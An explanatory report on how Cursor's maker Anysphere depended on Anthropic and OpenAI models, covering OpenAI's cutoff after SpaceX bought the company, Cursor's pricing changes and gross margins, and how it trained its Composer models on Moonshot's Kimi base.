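# Anysphere's dependence on Anthropic and OpenAI models, and whether Cursor is a wrapper

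## How Cursor gets its models, and how far it depends on Anthropic and OpenAI

Cursor is a code editor with built-in artificial intelligence. A programmer describes a change in plain English, and the software finds the relevant files, writes the code and can run commands to check the result. It writes the code using large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and generate text or code on request. Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes Cursor, grew by paying to use other companies' models, above all those of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models. Both suppliers also compete with it. Anthropic launched a coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with Codex in April, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. Because Cursor has relied on other companies' models, critics call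 it a "wrapper", a product whose value comes mostly from another company's model.

Michael Truell, now Cursor's chief executive, started Anysphere in early 2022 with three fellow programmers (Fortune, 2026). All four were students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. OpenAI was an early investor in Anysphere as well as a supplier. Its Startup Fund led the $8 million seed round that Anysphere announced in October 2023. Anysphere's annualized sales passed $100 million in January 2025 and had reached $3 billion by May 2026.

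By then SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had emerged as a buyer for Anysphere. SpaceX also owns the social network X (formerly Twitter) and xAI, which develops the Grok models. In April 2026 SpaceX announced that it had the right either to buy Anysphere for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for joint work, and in June Fortune reported that it would go ahead with the purchase. The all-stock deal closed on 14 August 2026. On 30 November SpaceX renamed the Cursor app Grok Build.

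### The path of a request

Suppose a programmer asks Cursor to fix a bug in a login page. The language model's only information about the project is the text sent with each request. The harness, which is the software around the model, selects that text, gives the model tools and applies its edits. Cursor's harness searches the project for files that seem relevant to the login page and combines them with the programmer's instruction and a list of actions the model can request, such as opening another file or running a test.

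The next step is to choose a model from a menu that offers two kinds, frontier and in-house. Frontier models are the most capable available at a given time, and their developers usually keep them on servers they own or rent. Cursor trains the in-house models itself, sometimes starting from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and train further. Composer 2, for instance, builds on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

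If the programmer picks Claude, the request leaves Cursor's control and goes through an API, a paid interface that lets one company's software send requests to another company's model. Anthropic sells access through its own API and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that those cloud marketplaces brought in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

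The model can only return text, which may be a proposed edit or a request to use one of the tools, so it cannot change the programmer's files directly. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. One instruction can set off many rounds while the agent reads files, edits them, runs the tests and corrects its own mistakes. At the end the programmer sees the changed lines and keeps or rejects them.

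Suppliers charge for each token, a small piece of text, that their models read or write. Sacra lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million of output, and the smaller Sonnet 5.5 at half that. If the harness sends Opus 40,000 tokens of code and instructions in one round and the model writes back 2,000, the input costs 16 cents and the output 4 cents. A task that needs twenty rounds of that size costs $4 at list price. Anthropic charges less for input that a customer sends repeatedly, and this discount lowers the cost considerably because each round resends much of the last one. The cost is still significant relative to a subscription. Five such tasks at list price would use up $20, the monthly price of Cursor's Pro plan in 2025.

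Cursor's customers mostly pay Cursor, and Cursor pays the model company. These payments make up most of Cursor's inference cost, which is the cost of running models on users' requests rather than training them. For a time, Cursor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, was negative.

Cursor's autocomplete feature, Tab, proposes the next edit while the programmer types, and it runs on Cursor's own models. Tab would therefore keep working if an outside supplier withdrew, but users who had picked one of that supplier's models for a long task would lose access to it.

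### What Cursor is worth to Anthropic

In 2025, Anthropic also appeared to depend on Cursor. The Information reported that two customers were bringing Anthropic about $1.2 billion when its revenue was running at about $4 billion a year. Some investors guessed that the two were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft-owned GitHub's coding assistant. 程 (2026) retells that report in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. 程 finds the guess reasonable because Cursor had said that its top subscription depended on multi-year deals with Anthropic and other model makers, and GitHub had been adding Claude to Copilot since 2024.

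It was still a guess, and it is hard to reconcile with Cursor's own sales, which were running at $500 million a year in June 2025. If Cursor accounted for half of the $1.2 billion, it would have been paying Anthropic $600 million, more than its own customers were paying it at that rate. A young company with investors' money can spend more than it earns for a while, and Copilot may have accounted for more than half. But the report is weak evidence that Cursor alone supplied 15% of Anthropic's income.

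Anthropic's preparations to go public produced better figures. In late September 2026, Reuters and the Financial Times published details from a confidential draft of its prospectus, which *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026) dates to June. In the draft, two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of revenue. 程 applies those percentages to 2025 revenue, which gives about $550 million per customer. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October, and an amendment on 2 November extended the accounts to the end of September. Sacra reports from the amended filing that no customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

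| Period | Share of Anthropic's revenue | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, at an annual rate of about $4 billion | Two largest customers: about 30% together | The Information, retold by 程 |
| 2025, full year | Two unnamed customers: 12% each | 程, from the leaked draft |
| January to September 2026 | Five largest: about 25%; none above 10% | Fried and Sacra |
| July to September 2026 | Five largest: 21% | Sacra |

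These figures are consistent once their dates are considered, because Anthropic grew much bigger between the first two rows and the last two. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $4.585 billion in the whole of 2025, then $4.731 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.555 billion in the second. The nine-month total was $33.242 billion. A customer that accounted for 12% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue would have had to spend about $4 billion in those nine months to keep its share.

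Cursor could hardly have exceeded 10% of Anthropic's revenue. At the $3 billion annual rate of May 2026, nine months of its sales come to $2.25 billion. Even if Cursor had paid all of that to Anthropic, it would have accounted for about 7% of Anthropic's revenue, so we can infer little about Cursor in particular from the statement that no customer exceeded 10%. The statement is consistent with Cursor having less weight with Anthropic by the autumn of 2026 than in 2025, because Anthropic's other customers had grown so fast. The largest customers as a group also accounted for a shrinking share of revenue. If the top five were the same companies all year, subtracting the third quarter from the nine-month total puts them at roughly 29% of revenue in the first half, compared with 21% in the third quarter.

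Buyers could also leave, which kept some balance in the relationship. Many of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract, 程 notes, and both Cursor and Copilot let users choose among several companies' models. Sacra, citing a November 2026 Forbes report, says that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software to lawyers, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic released a competing legal product.

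### How suppliers withdraw

Cursor's first warning about relying on Anthropic came from what happened to Windsurf, a competitor that made a similar code editor and also offered Claude in it. In the spring of 2025, reports circulated that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. In early June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic was cutting off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the Claude 3 models, with less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said soon afterwards that it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI, and that computing capacity was short. Windsurf rushed to find capacity at other companies that hosted Claude, and its users could still connect with their own Anthropic accounts. The OpenAI purchase that had prompted the cutoff never closed.

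Cursor got much longer notice fourteen months later. On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would wind down its contract to supply Cursor. It used a change-of-control clause, which let it cancel for a limited time after Cursor got a new owner. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) gives a proposed shutoff date of 12 November, the longest notice the contract allowed, and adds that Cursor would receive no new OpenAI models in the meantime. That excluded Astra, the model OpenAI was then preparing. Cursor sells access to the best models and becomes less appealing as soon as a new one is released without it, so this restriction affected it well before the shutoff date.

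OpenAI's stated reason was distrust of the buyer. It wrote that Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and that Musk admitted under oath earlier in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Hart (2026), in *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Model Supply After SpaceX's $60 Billion Acquisition*, describes the contract as a data licensing deal and the violation as xAI's use of the outputs of OpenAI's models. OpenAI made no complaint about Cursor itself, and praised its team.

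OpenAI may have had other motives. It sells Codex to the same programmers, and Cursor now belonged to SpaceX, which also owned a competing model developer. Musk, who leads SpaceX, had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for $150 billion, and a federal jury had ruled against him earlier in the year because he filed too late (Shah and Kalia, *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*). These possible motives don't show that the stated reason was a pretext, but they do mean that better conduct by Cursor would probably not have saved the contract.

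Musk replied on X, "I couldn't care less." Truell, by then an executive at SpaceX, was more conciliatory and said his company was talking with OpenAI to resolve the matter. He also played down the loss, putting OpenAI's models at 5% of Cursor's AI traffic, according to Hart. Other accounts give the 5% as a share of users.

A count of users would include somebody who turned to GPT once a month. A count of traffic depends on what counts as a request. If it includes every Tab suggestion, which Cursor's own models produce by the million, any outside supplier will look small, even one that handles the longest and most expensive tasks. Neither count measures money. Truell also had a strong reason to reassure customers that week. His figure is decent evidence that Cursor could go on working without OpenAI, but it doesn't show how much of the paid, difficult work OpenAI's models were doing, or what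 Claude's share was.

The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) also judged that OpenAI had less leverage than it appeared to have, because Cursor and SpaceX's AI division had released Grok 4.5 together in July and it was already available on every Cursor plan. Cursor's users were in a weaker position. Since September 2025, European Union rules have let cloud customers switch providers on two months' notice and take their data with them within 30 days. It is unsettled whether those rules cover model APIs, and they protect only customers who want to leave a supplier. If the supplier withdraws instead, a developer in Europe has only the notice period in a contract between two other companies.

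Users could partly get round the withdrawal by giving Cursor their own API key, a code that identifies whose account a request belongs to. The user then pays OpenAI directly, and Cursor no longer needs a supply contract for those requests. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, points out that OpenAI's models can therefore remain in the app, but that a personal key cannot reproduce the features that depend on model access routed through Cursor. A key restores GPT in chat and leaves Tab on Cursor's built-in models, according to Pipeline Mag's *OpenAI Cutting Off Cursor Shows Who Really Owns Your Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated article that cites Cursor's documentation. The second bill is a nuisance for an individual, and a company with hundreds of programmers also has to approve another supplier and manage another account.

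OpenAI proposed the 12 November date while Truell was still hoping for a settlement, so the date alone doesn't prove that Cursor lost access to OpenAI's models that day. As of early December 2026, Cursor offers models including Grok, Claude and those of Google DeepMind, which is consistent with the shutoff having gone ahead. When SpaceX renamed the app, it told users that it would continue to support other companies' models.

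### Why Anthropic stayed

Shah and Kalia report that hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company planned to increase the computing capacity behind Claude in Cursor. Given its reasoning about Windsurf, Anthropic might have been expected to leave Cursor as well, since SpaceX develops Grok and selling Claude to a SpaceX subsidiary means selling it to a competitor.

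One large difference is that Anthropic rents computers from SpaceX. In May 2026 the two signed agreements that give Anthropic capacity in Colossus and Colossus II, SpaceX's AI data centers. According to SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months, and either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. That adds up to nearly $45 billion over the full term, the total given in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

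By October the contract had grown to as much as $3.1 billion a month and $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Fried's account of Anthropic's prospectus. At that rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX more in a month than Cursor's customers were paying in a year as of May. Anthropic accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, more than the US government, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Stanciuc's *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (2026).

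Anthropic and SpaceX each have something to lose from a quarrel over Cursor. Anthropic needs the machines, and SpaceX would risk a third of its revenue if it misused Claude in the way OpenAI feared it would misuse GPT. This is an inference from the size of the payments, and Anthropic may simply have seen a chance to take over the work OpenAI was giving up. Either way, Cursor's supply of Claude now depends partly on a data center deal that Anysphere had no part in before SpaceX bought it.

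Either party can end the computing deal with 90 days' notice. Musk wrote on X in May that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's." The amended terms keep the 90-day notice period but delay the date from which either party can give notice (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). There are now two agreements. Either party can give notice on one from January 2027 and on the other from March, so the first could end in early April 2027 and the second at the end of May.

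## How the cost of models set Cursor's margins

Ordinary software costs its maker very little to run for one more customer. Cursor has to pay a supplier each time a customer uses a frontier model. Dotan (2025), in *Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost*, puts the usual gross margin of subscription software at 70% to 80%. The formula is:

gross margin = (revenue − direct cost of serving customers) ÷ revenue

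If a subscriber pays $20 a month and their API calls cost Cursor $30, Cursor's margin on that subscriber is (20 − 30) ÷ 20, or −50%. If the calls cost only $5, the margin would be 75%, which is normal for software.

Light users can subsidize heavy ones, but only up to a point. Suppose ten people pay $20 each, nine of them use $10 of API calls and the tenth uses $150. Cursor would take in $200 and spend $240, a margin of minus 20%, even though nine of its ten customers are profitable. Coding agents make such heavy users more likely because they make many calls per instruction. Dotan's sources said that Cursor's largest losses came from some individual developers on flat subscriptions whose usage left Cursor with huge Anthropic bills.

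### The 2025 pricing change

Until June 2025, the $20 Pro plan included 500 requests a month to outside models, and a request to one of Anthropic's Sonnet models counted as two, according to a company post that Willison quotes in *Cursor* (2025). A table posted on the Cursor forum shows that after the 500th request, the user either waited in a slower queue or paid about 4 cents for each further request.

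A request turned out to be a poor unit for billing. The company explained in its post that newer models could use more tokens on long tasks, and that the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones. Cursor charged 4 cents a request and counted a call to Sonnet as two requests, so it collected 8 cents whether the user wanted a line explained or a feature built.

At about the same time, on 30 May 2025, Anthropic introduced Priority Tier for large customers, according to the technology writer Edward Zitron, quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *Cursor's Conundrum*. Customers committed to a set number of tokens per minute on a particular model for one to twelve months. In return, Anthropic gave their requests priority and aimed for 99.5% uptime. Requests above the committed amount went to the standard tier. Anthropic no longer sells these commitments.

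On 16 June Anysphere introduced Ultra, a $200-a-month plan with 20 times as much usage as Pro, and replaced Pro's request limit with a limit on computing. It first described the new Pro plan as unlimited, subject to rate limits. By early July it was stating Pro's allowance in dollars, as $20 a month of frontier model usage at API prices, with more available at cost. Tab stayed unlimited, as did Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

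Many users learned of the change from unexpected charges. On Cursor's forum, an annual subscriber complained of a "really bad deal" and pointed out that users still could not see the rate limits. On 4 July the company apologized for communicating the change badly and offered refunds for unexpected charges since 16 June. Users who had opted out could keep the old plan and its slow queue, but a Cursor staff member confirmed in the *Pricing Megathread and Q&A* that extra requests would no longer cost a fixed 4 cents.

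The size of the cut depended on how people used Cursor. *Cursor's 500 requests => "unlimited" => 225 requests*, published by Cursor's competitor Kilo, describes it as a halving, from 500 requests to the roughly 225 Sonnet 4 requests that $20 now bought a typical user. But if each Sonnet request had counted as two, the old allowance covered only 250 of them, and the typical Sonnet user lost about 10%. At 225 requests for $20, a typical request cost about 9 cents, close to the 8 cents Cursor had been collecting. The old price was therefore roughly right for ordinary requests but far too low for the hardest ones. Heavy users lost the most, because they now paid the full cost of long tasks and could no longer fall back on the slow queue.

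### Did Anthropic's terms force the change?

Zitron argues that Anthropic used Priority Tier to charge Cursor more for an acceptable level of service, and that Cursor passed the increase on to its users. *Anthropic Is Bleeding Out*, from his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, repeats the argument and notes that Anthropic had also released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on 22 May.

The claim that Anthropic charged Cursor more fits the timing, since Cursor changed its plans 17 days after the new tier appeared. Ultra also depended on long-term supply deals, which Cursor mentioned when it announced Ultra. The prices in those deals are not public, so the claim is conjecture.

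Priority Tier did not necessarily raise the price of a token. In an earlier version of its documentation, Anthropic promised predictable spending and discounts for longer commitments. A customer could still pay more overall if it reserved enough capacity for its busiest hours and left much of it unused at night.

Anysphere's own explanation was that agents were using more tokens per request, which would have raised its costs even if model prices hadn't risen. Other companies had the same trouble that summer. *Cursor's new pricing structure explained* (Sawers, 2025) reports that Anthropic imposed stricter weekly caps on its own Claude subscribers and that Replit, another coding company, began charging according to the effort a task took. Anthropic doesn't pay API prices for its own models, so its caps suggest that heavy agent use was straining flat-rate subscriptions regardless of supply terms.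 Cursor would probably have had to abandon its request limit anyway, though Anthropic's terms may have affected the timing.

The new plans limited Cursor's losses on each subscriber but did not guarantee a profit. *Cursor*, a 2026 profile by Amplifying, a firm that tracks coding agents, lists how much API usage each plan included. The last column below shows Cursor's margin if a subscriber used the whole allowance and Cursor paid list price for it.

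| Plan | Monthly price | Included usage at API prices | Margin if fully used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | $20 | 0% |
| Pro+ | $60 | $70 | −17% |
| Ultra | $200 | $400 | −100% |

Cursor also gives subscribers some bonus usage, which would lower these margins further. But many subscribers leave part of their allowance unused, and Cursor may pay its suppliers less than list price. It can also serve some requests with its own cheaper models.

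### Reported margins and revenue

In August 2025, two months after the new plans arrived, Dotan reported that Cursor's gross margin was still negative overall, though it varied from week to week. He also reported a monthly cash burn in single digits, presumably millions of dollars, when revenue was at least $42 million a month. If that is right, Cursor's loss on serving customers was probably less than a quarter of its revenue, unless cash from prepaid annual subscriptions was covering a larger loss.

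Losses may have been fairly recent. Ding, in *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption*, cites people close to the company who said it had a slightly positive gross margin for at least its first year of reselling models.

The Information later reported a margin of minus 23% for the quarter ending in January 2026. It added in late April that the margin had only recently turned positive. Sacra's *Cursor*, a company profile, also describes a slight gross profit as of April.

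| Date | Annualized revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Above $500 million | Negative |
| November 2025 | $1 billion | Not reported |
| Quarter ending January 2026 | Not reported | −23% |
| March 2026 | $2.7 billion | Not reported |
| April 2026 | Not reported | Slightly positive |
| May 2026 | $3 billion; Sacra estimates $4 billion | Not reported |

A company with large fixed costs can become profitable by growing, but one that spends $1.23 to serve each dollar of revenue loses twice as much when its sales double. At an annual rate of $1 billion, Cursor would have revenue of $250 million a quarter, and a gross margin of minus 23% would mean a quarterly loss of about $58 million before salaries, office rent or training new models. Cursor was growing quickly that winter, so the actual loss was probably larger.

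The average also combines large enterprise accounts, which had a positive gross margin in April, with individual accounts, which still lost money, according to Sacra. Dotan had described the same split the previous August and attributed it to pricing, because enterprise customers paid for usage as well as for each seat. Running agents all day would therefore raise a company's bill but not that of an individual on a flat plan.

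Sacra estimates that large corporate buyers now account for about 60% of revenue. As a hypothetical example, if their margin were 20% and everyone else's were minus 30%, Cursor would break even overall. With margins like these, Cursor could improve its average by selling more to companies, even if it lost as much as before on each individual.

Gross margin also depends on accounting. The Information names Cursor as an example of a startup that books part of its inference cost as marketing, an expense that gross margin excludes. This is arguably reasonable for free users, since a company gives away usage partly to win paying customers. If a company with $100 of revenue and $123 of inference cost books $25 of that cost as marketing, its direct cost falls to $98 and its gross margin rises from minus 23% to plus 2%, but it still loses $23.

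This makes Cursor's small profit in April hard to interpret. Its margin was just above zero and could turn negative if the company counted all its inference as a direct cost. The improvement since January is more informative, provided the accounting stayed the same.

Since the sale, outsiders have had less information about Cursor's margins. SpaceX groups Cursor with its computing leases in one AI segment. In *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, Gerut (2026) reports that the segment's revenue nearly tripled to $7.56 billion in the third quarter, but gives no separate margin for Cursor.

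### Buying from a rival

Claude Code also competes with Cursor on price, because Anthropic sells it by flat subscription. In an internal analysis reported by Forbes in early 2026, Anysphere estimated that a $200 monthly plan could use up to $2,000 of computing in 2025. A separate person who had seen analyses of Anthropic's spending put the later figure at about $5,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute*.

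Both figures describe what the heaviest users could consume. *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* gives a more ordinary case. Its author, Willison, who considered himself a moderately heavy user, checked his own usage in May 2026. Over 30 days he had used $1,200 worth of Claude Code tokens at API prices on a $100 plan, and $980 worth of OpenAI's Codex on another $100 plan.

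Cursor would find such offers hard to match. Its $200 Ultra plan included $400 of usage at API prices, a fifth of the lower estimate for Claude Code. If an Ultra subscriber used $5,000 of Claude in a month and Cursor paid list price, it would lose $4,800 on that customer.

Anthropic's loss on such a customer would be much smaller, because API prices include its markup. Alderson, in *no it doesnt cost anthropic 5k per claude code user*, compares Claude Opus 4.6, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, with large open-weight models hosted by competing companies. One of these, Qwen 3.5, cost $0.39 and $2.34, less than a tenth as much. If Anthropic's costs are around a tenth of its API prices, $5,000 of usage costs it about $500, and it loses $300 on a $200 plan. Alderson adds that the average Claude Code user consumes about $180 a month at API prices, which would cost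 Anthropic about $18 to serve.

That estimate depends on Opus being similar in size to the open-weight models, which Anthropic has not confirmed. Anthropic's accounts give a looser upper limit. According to Sacra, its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its compute and infrastructure expense, or about 58 cents of expense per dollar of revenue. Because that expense covers more than serving customers, $5,000 of API usage would, on that average, cost Anthropic less than $2,900. This is well above Alderson's $500, but it still suggests that the $5,000 figure greatly overstates the subsidy.

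Cursor is worse off if its supplier charges a high markup on API prices than if the supplier heavily subsidizes its own subscriptions. A supplier that loses thousands of dollars on each heavy user will eventually have to raise its prices or limit usage. But if the supplier's costs are low, it can keep its subscriptions cheap for years while Cursor continues to pay close to the API price.

Ding argues that Anthropic deliberately priced Claude Code to keep resellers unprofitable, and estimates that its tokens cost a developer about a fifth of what Cursor paid. The prices are consistent with that account, but also with ordinary competition for subscribers. Willison got a similar bargain from OpenAI, which suggests that both companies were competing for programmers and that their prices would have hurt Cursor's margins even if neither was targeting it.

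The investor Chris Paik, also quoted by MBI Deep Dives, points out that Cursor controlled neither the quality of the best models nor their cost. If it switched to weaker models, demanding users would leave, and if it kept the best ones at a flat price, heavy users would become increasingly expensive to serve. Raising prices was risky too. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026, later price increases were pushing some enterprise customers toward Claude Code. Competition among suppliers gave Cursor some relief, and when OpenAI's GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, Dotan thought it might be a "liferaft".

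### How much an in-house model can save

Cursor could also lower its costs by sending some work to its in-house models. Sacra attributes the April improvement to greater use of Composer and to sending more requests to cheaper models.

A simple calculation gives a sense of how much work Cursor had to move. Start with the margin of minus 23%, so that each $1.00 of revenue costs $1.23 to serve, and assume that all of this goes on outside models. Assume also that an in-house model does the same task for a fifth of the price. The one-fifth is illustrative. If Cursor moves a share *s* of its spending to the in-house model, it breaks even when:

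1.23 × (1 − *s*) + 1.23 × *s* ÷ 5 = 1.00

The answer is *s* = 0.234, or about 23%. Cursor does work itself for 5.75 cents that it had been paying its suppliers 28.75 cents to do, which saves the 23 cents it was losing.

The result doesn't depend much on the one-fifth figure. Amplifying lists the average cost per task in a set of coding tests as $1.47 with Claude Opus 4.7 in Cursor, $0.44 with the fast version of Composer 2.5 and $0.07 with the standard version, all at API prices. At those ratios, Cursor would break even by moving about 27% of its spending to the fast version or 20% to the standard one. The Composer costs are based on what Cursor charges, and its own running costs may differ.

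Quality matters more, because the saving depends on users accepting the cheaper model's answers. Composer 2.5 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.7 in those tests, 62.9 against 61.2, but it came out in May, after the margin had turned positive. Its predecessor, Composer 2, also cost 7 cents a task but scored only 48.5. If a weaker model needs several attempts, or the user gives up and asks Claude instead, much of the saving disappears.

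Cursor would have to move far more of its spending in-house to reach the margins of ordinary software than to break even. On the same one-fifth assumption, it would have to move about 95% to reach a gross margin of 70%.

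## Cursor's own models, from autocomplete to Grok

Cursor trained its own models partly to save money and partly for speed. In October 2025, it released Composer, its first model for coding agents. Willison noted at the time that Cursor advertised Composer as four times as fast as similarly intelligent models.

Cursor also had reason to worry about its suppliers. The Executive Brief's *Michael Truell told Cursor to cancel meetings and build its own AI model* reports that employees' concerns were already high after Anthropic cut off Windsurf. Before Claude Code came out, Anthropic executives privately told Cursor's leaders that it was more a research effort than a commercial push. By February 2026, Claude Code was bringing in $2.5 billion a year, about $500 million more than Cursor.

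The same article describes an "emergency" staff meeting on 5 January 2026, at which Truell announced that Cursor needed to build its own model. Forbes's *Cursor Goes To War For AI Coding Dominance* (2026), republished by QOSHE, confirms that a meeting took place that day and describes slides titled "War Time" and a new top priority, to build the best coding model. Over the holidays, employees had tried Claude Opus 4.5 and realized that developers no longer needed to review every line it wrote, which made a code editor less necessary.

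But Forbes doesn't call the meeting an emergency. The Executive Brief attributes that word to an unnamed employee and doesn't identify the publication that interviewed them. Its account also makes the decision look more sudden than it was. Composer had been out for about two months, so the meeting gave new urgency to work Cursor had already begun.

### From Tab to Composer

Tab, the autocomplete feature, learns from users' reactions. Each time it proposes an edit, the programmer accepts or rejects it, and Cursor uses those decisions to train the next version. Suppose the training process gives the model 3 points for an accepted suggestion, takes away 1 for a rejected one and gives nothing if the model stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected score for making a suggestion is:

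3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so the model learns to make no suggestion when its confidence is lower. A larger penalty for rejections would make it suggest even less often. Cursor sees these reactions directly because they happen in its editor, whereas a company that only supplies a model through an API usually doesn't.

Composer handles longer tasks. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it needs less computation than its total size suggests. Cursor specialized it for coding through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well.

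According to Forbes, its successor, Composer 1.5, was the second most popular model in Cursor by March 2026, and about 20 researchers were then working on the Composer models. Composer 1.5 cost Cursor much less to run than Anthropic's large models, but Cursor charged users $3.50 per million input tokens for it, twice what it charged for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex.

### How Cursor trained Composer 2

Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026 and described its training in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor built it from Kimi K2.5, Moonshot AI's open-weight model, which has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Cursor first continued Kimi's original training, which teaches a model to predict the next token of a text, using mostly code. It used passages of about 32,000 tokens for most of this stage, then extended them to 256,000 so the model could handle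 large projects.

Reinforcement learning came next:

1. Cursor selects a task, such as a bug report, and loads the relevant code into a virtual machine with tools like those in the Cursor app.
2. The model attempts the task several times, working much as it would for a customer.
3. Each attempt receives a score, based on whether the code is correct, concise and well engineered. Cursor adds smaller rewards and penalties for habits such as communicating clearly or leaving a to-do list unfinished.
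4. The training software subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score.
5. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that the actions in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

If four attempts score 1, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 0.75, so the three successes get +0.25 each and the failure gets −0.75. Some versions of this method also divide these adjustments by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Cursor left that step out because scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.99 would then produce the same adjustments as 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the model would learn as much from a trivial flaw as from a complete failure.

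Cursor also penalizes effort, so that the model doesn't spend ten minutes on a one-line fix. The penalty for an amount of effort *x*, which combines tokens, tool calls and turns, is:

penalty = ((1 + *kx*)^(1 − *q*) − 1) ÷ (*k*(1 − *q*))

The constants *k* and *q* control how quickly the curve flattens. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 2, for example, the penalty is *x* ÷ (1 + *x*), so going from one unit of effort to two adds 0.17, but going from nine to ten adds less than 0.01. The model learns to be quick on easy requests without giving up early on hard ones.

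Cursor runs a copy of its production software during training, so Composer trains in almost the same harness that customers use. This should make Composer better inside Cursor, but it also complicates comparisons with other models. Cursor ran most of the tests in the table below in its own harness, and each model's developer reported the figures in brackets.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
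|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

Cursor builds its own benchmark, CursorBench, from its engineers' coding sessions. A typical task requires changing 181 lines and comes with a 390-character description. Typical SWE-bench tasks require changing 7 to 10 lines and come with much longer descriptions. Composer 2 looks strongest on CursorBench, which is probably closer to real work but can't be checked by outsiders. It trails GPT-5.4 on the two public benchmarks, by 13 points on Terminal-Bench if OpenAI's own figure is used.

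### The Kimi disclosure

Cursor did not name Kimi when it launched Composer 2. An outside developer identified the base model, and Moonshot then congratulated Cursor in a public statement quoted by Willison. Moonshot said Cursor was using Kimi through Fireworks AI, which hosts models, in an authorized commercial partnership. Cursor therefore had permission, and the remaining complaint was about disclosure. Two weeks earlier, Forbes had reported that the Composer models were based on Chinese models such as DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, but customers could not tell from Cursor's announcement which one they were using.

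Cursor responded that the base model, Kimi, accounted for only about a quarter of the compute used to train the final model. If so, Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as Kimi's had, and Cursor did far more than rename Kimi.

Cursor's share of the training compute doesn't show that three quarters of Composer 2's ability came from Cursor. Compute is the amount of arithmetic done in training, and each additional unit improves a model less. In Cursor's continued training on code, prediction error fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training, so each further improvement of the same size took several times as much work. If every doubling of compute brought an equal gain, quadrupling it would add only two doublings to the many that had gone into the base model.

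The base also made the later training possible. A model that starts with random parameters would fail every coding task, so all its attempts would score the same and step 4 would leave nothing to learn from. Cursor found evidence that a good starting point matters when it gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of extra training on code, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it.

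Comparing Composer 2 with Kimi is a better way to judge what Cursor added. In Cursor's harness, Kimi scored 36.0 on CursorBench and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 beat Kimi by 8.6 points in the same harness but beat Moonshot's own result for Kimi by only 0.7 points, so much of the gain may reflect a better fit with Cursor's tools. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 beat even Moonshot's figure by 11 points. Cursor clearly made Kimi better at agentic coding, but nobody has tested how well its method would have worked on a much weaker base model.

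### Composer 2.5

Cursor said at launch that Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, was built on Kimi K2.5, the same base as its predecessor. According to BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, a chart from Cursor attributed 85% of the compute to its own training and 7.5% each to Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5. If Cursor counted the base in the same way both times, its own training grew from 3 times the base's compute to 5.7 times, which reduced the base's share of the total.

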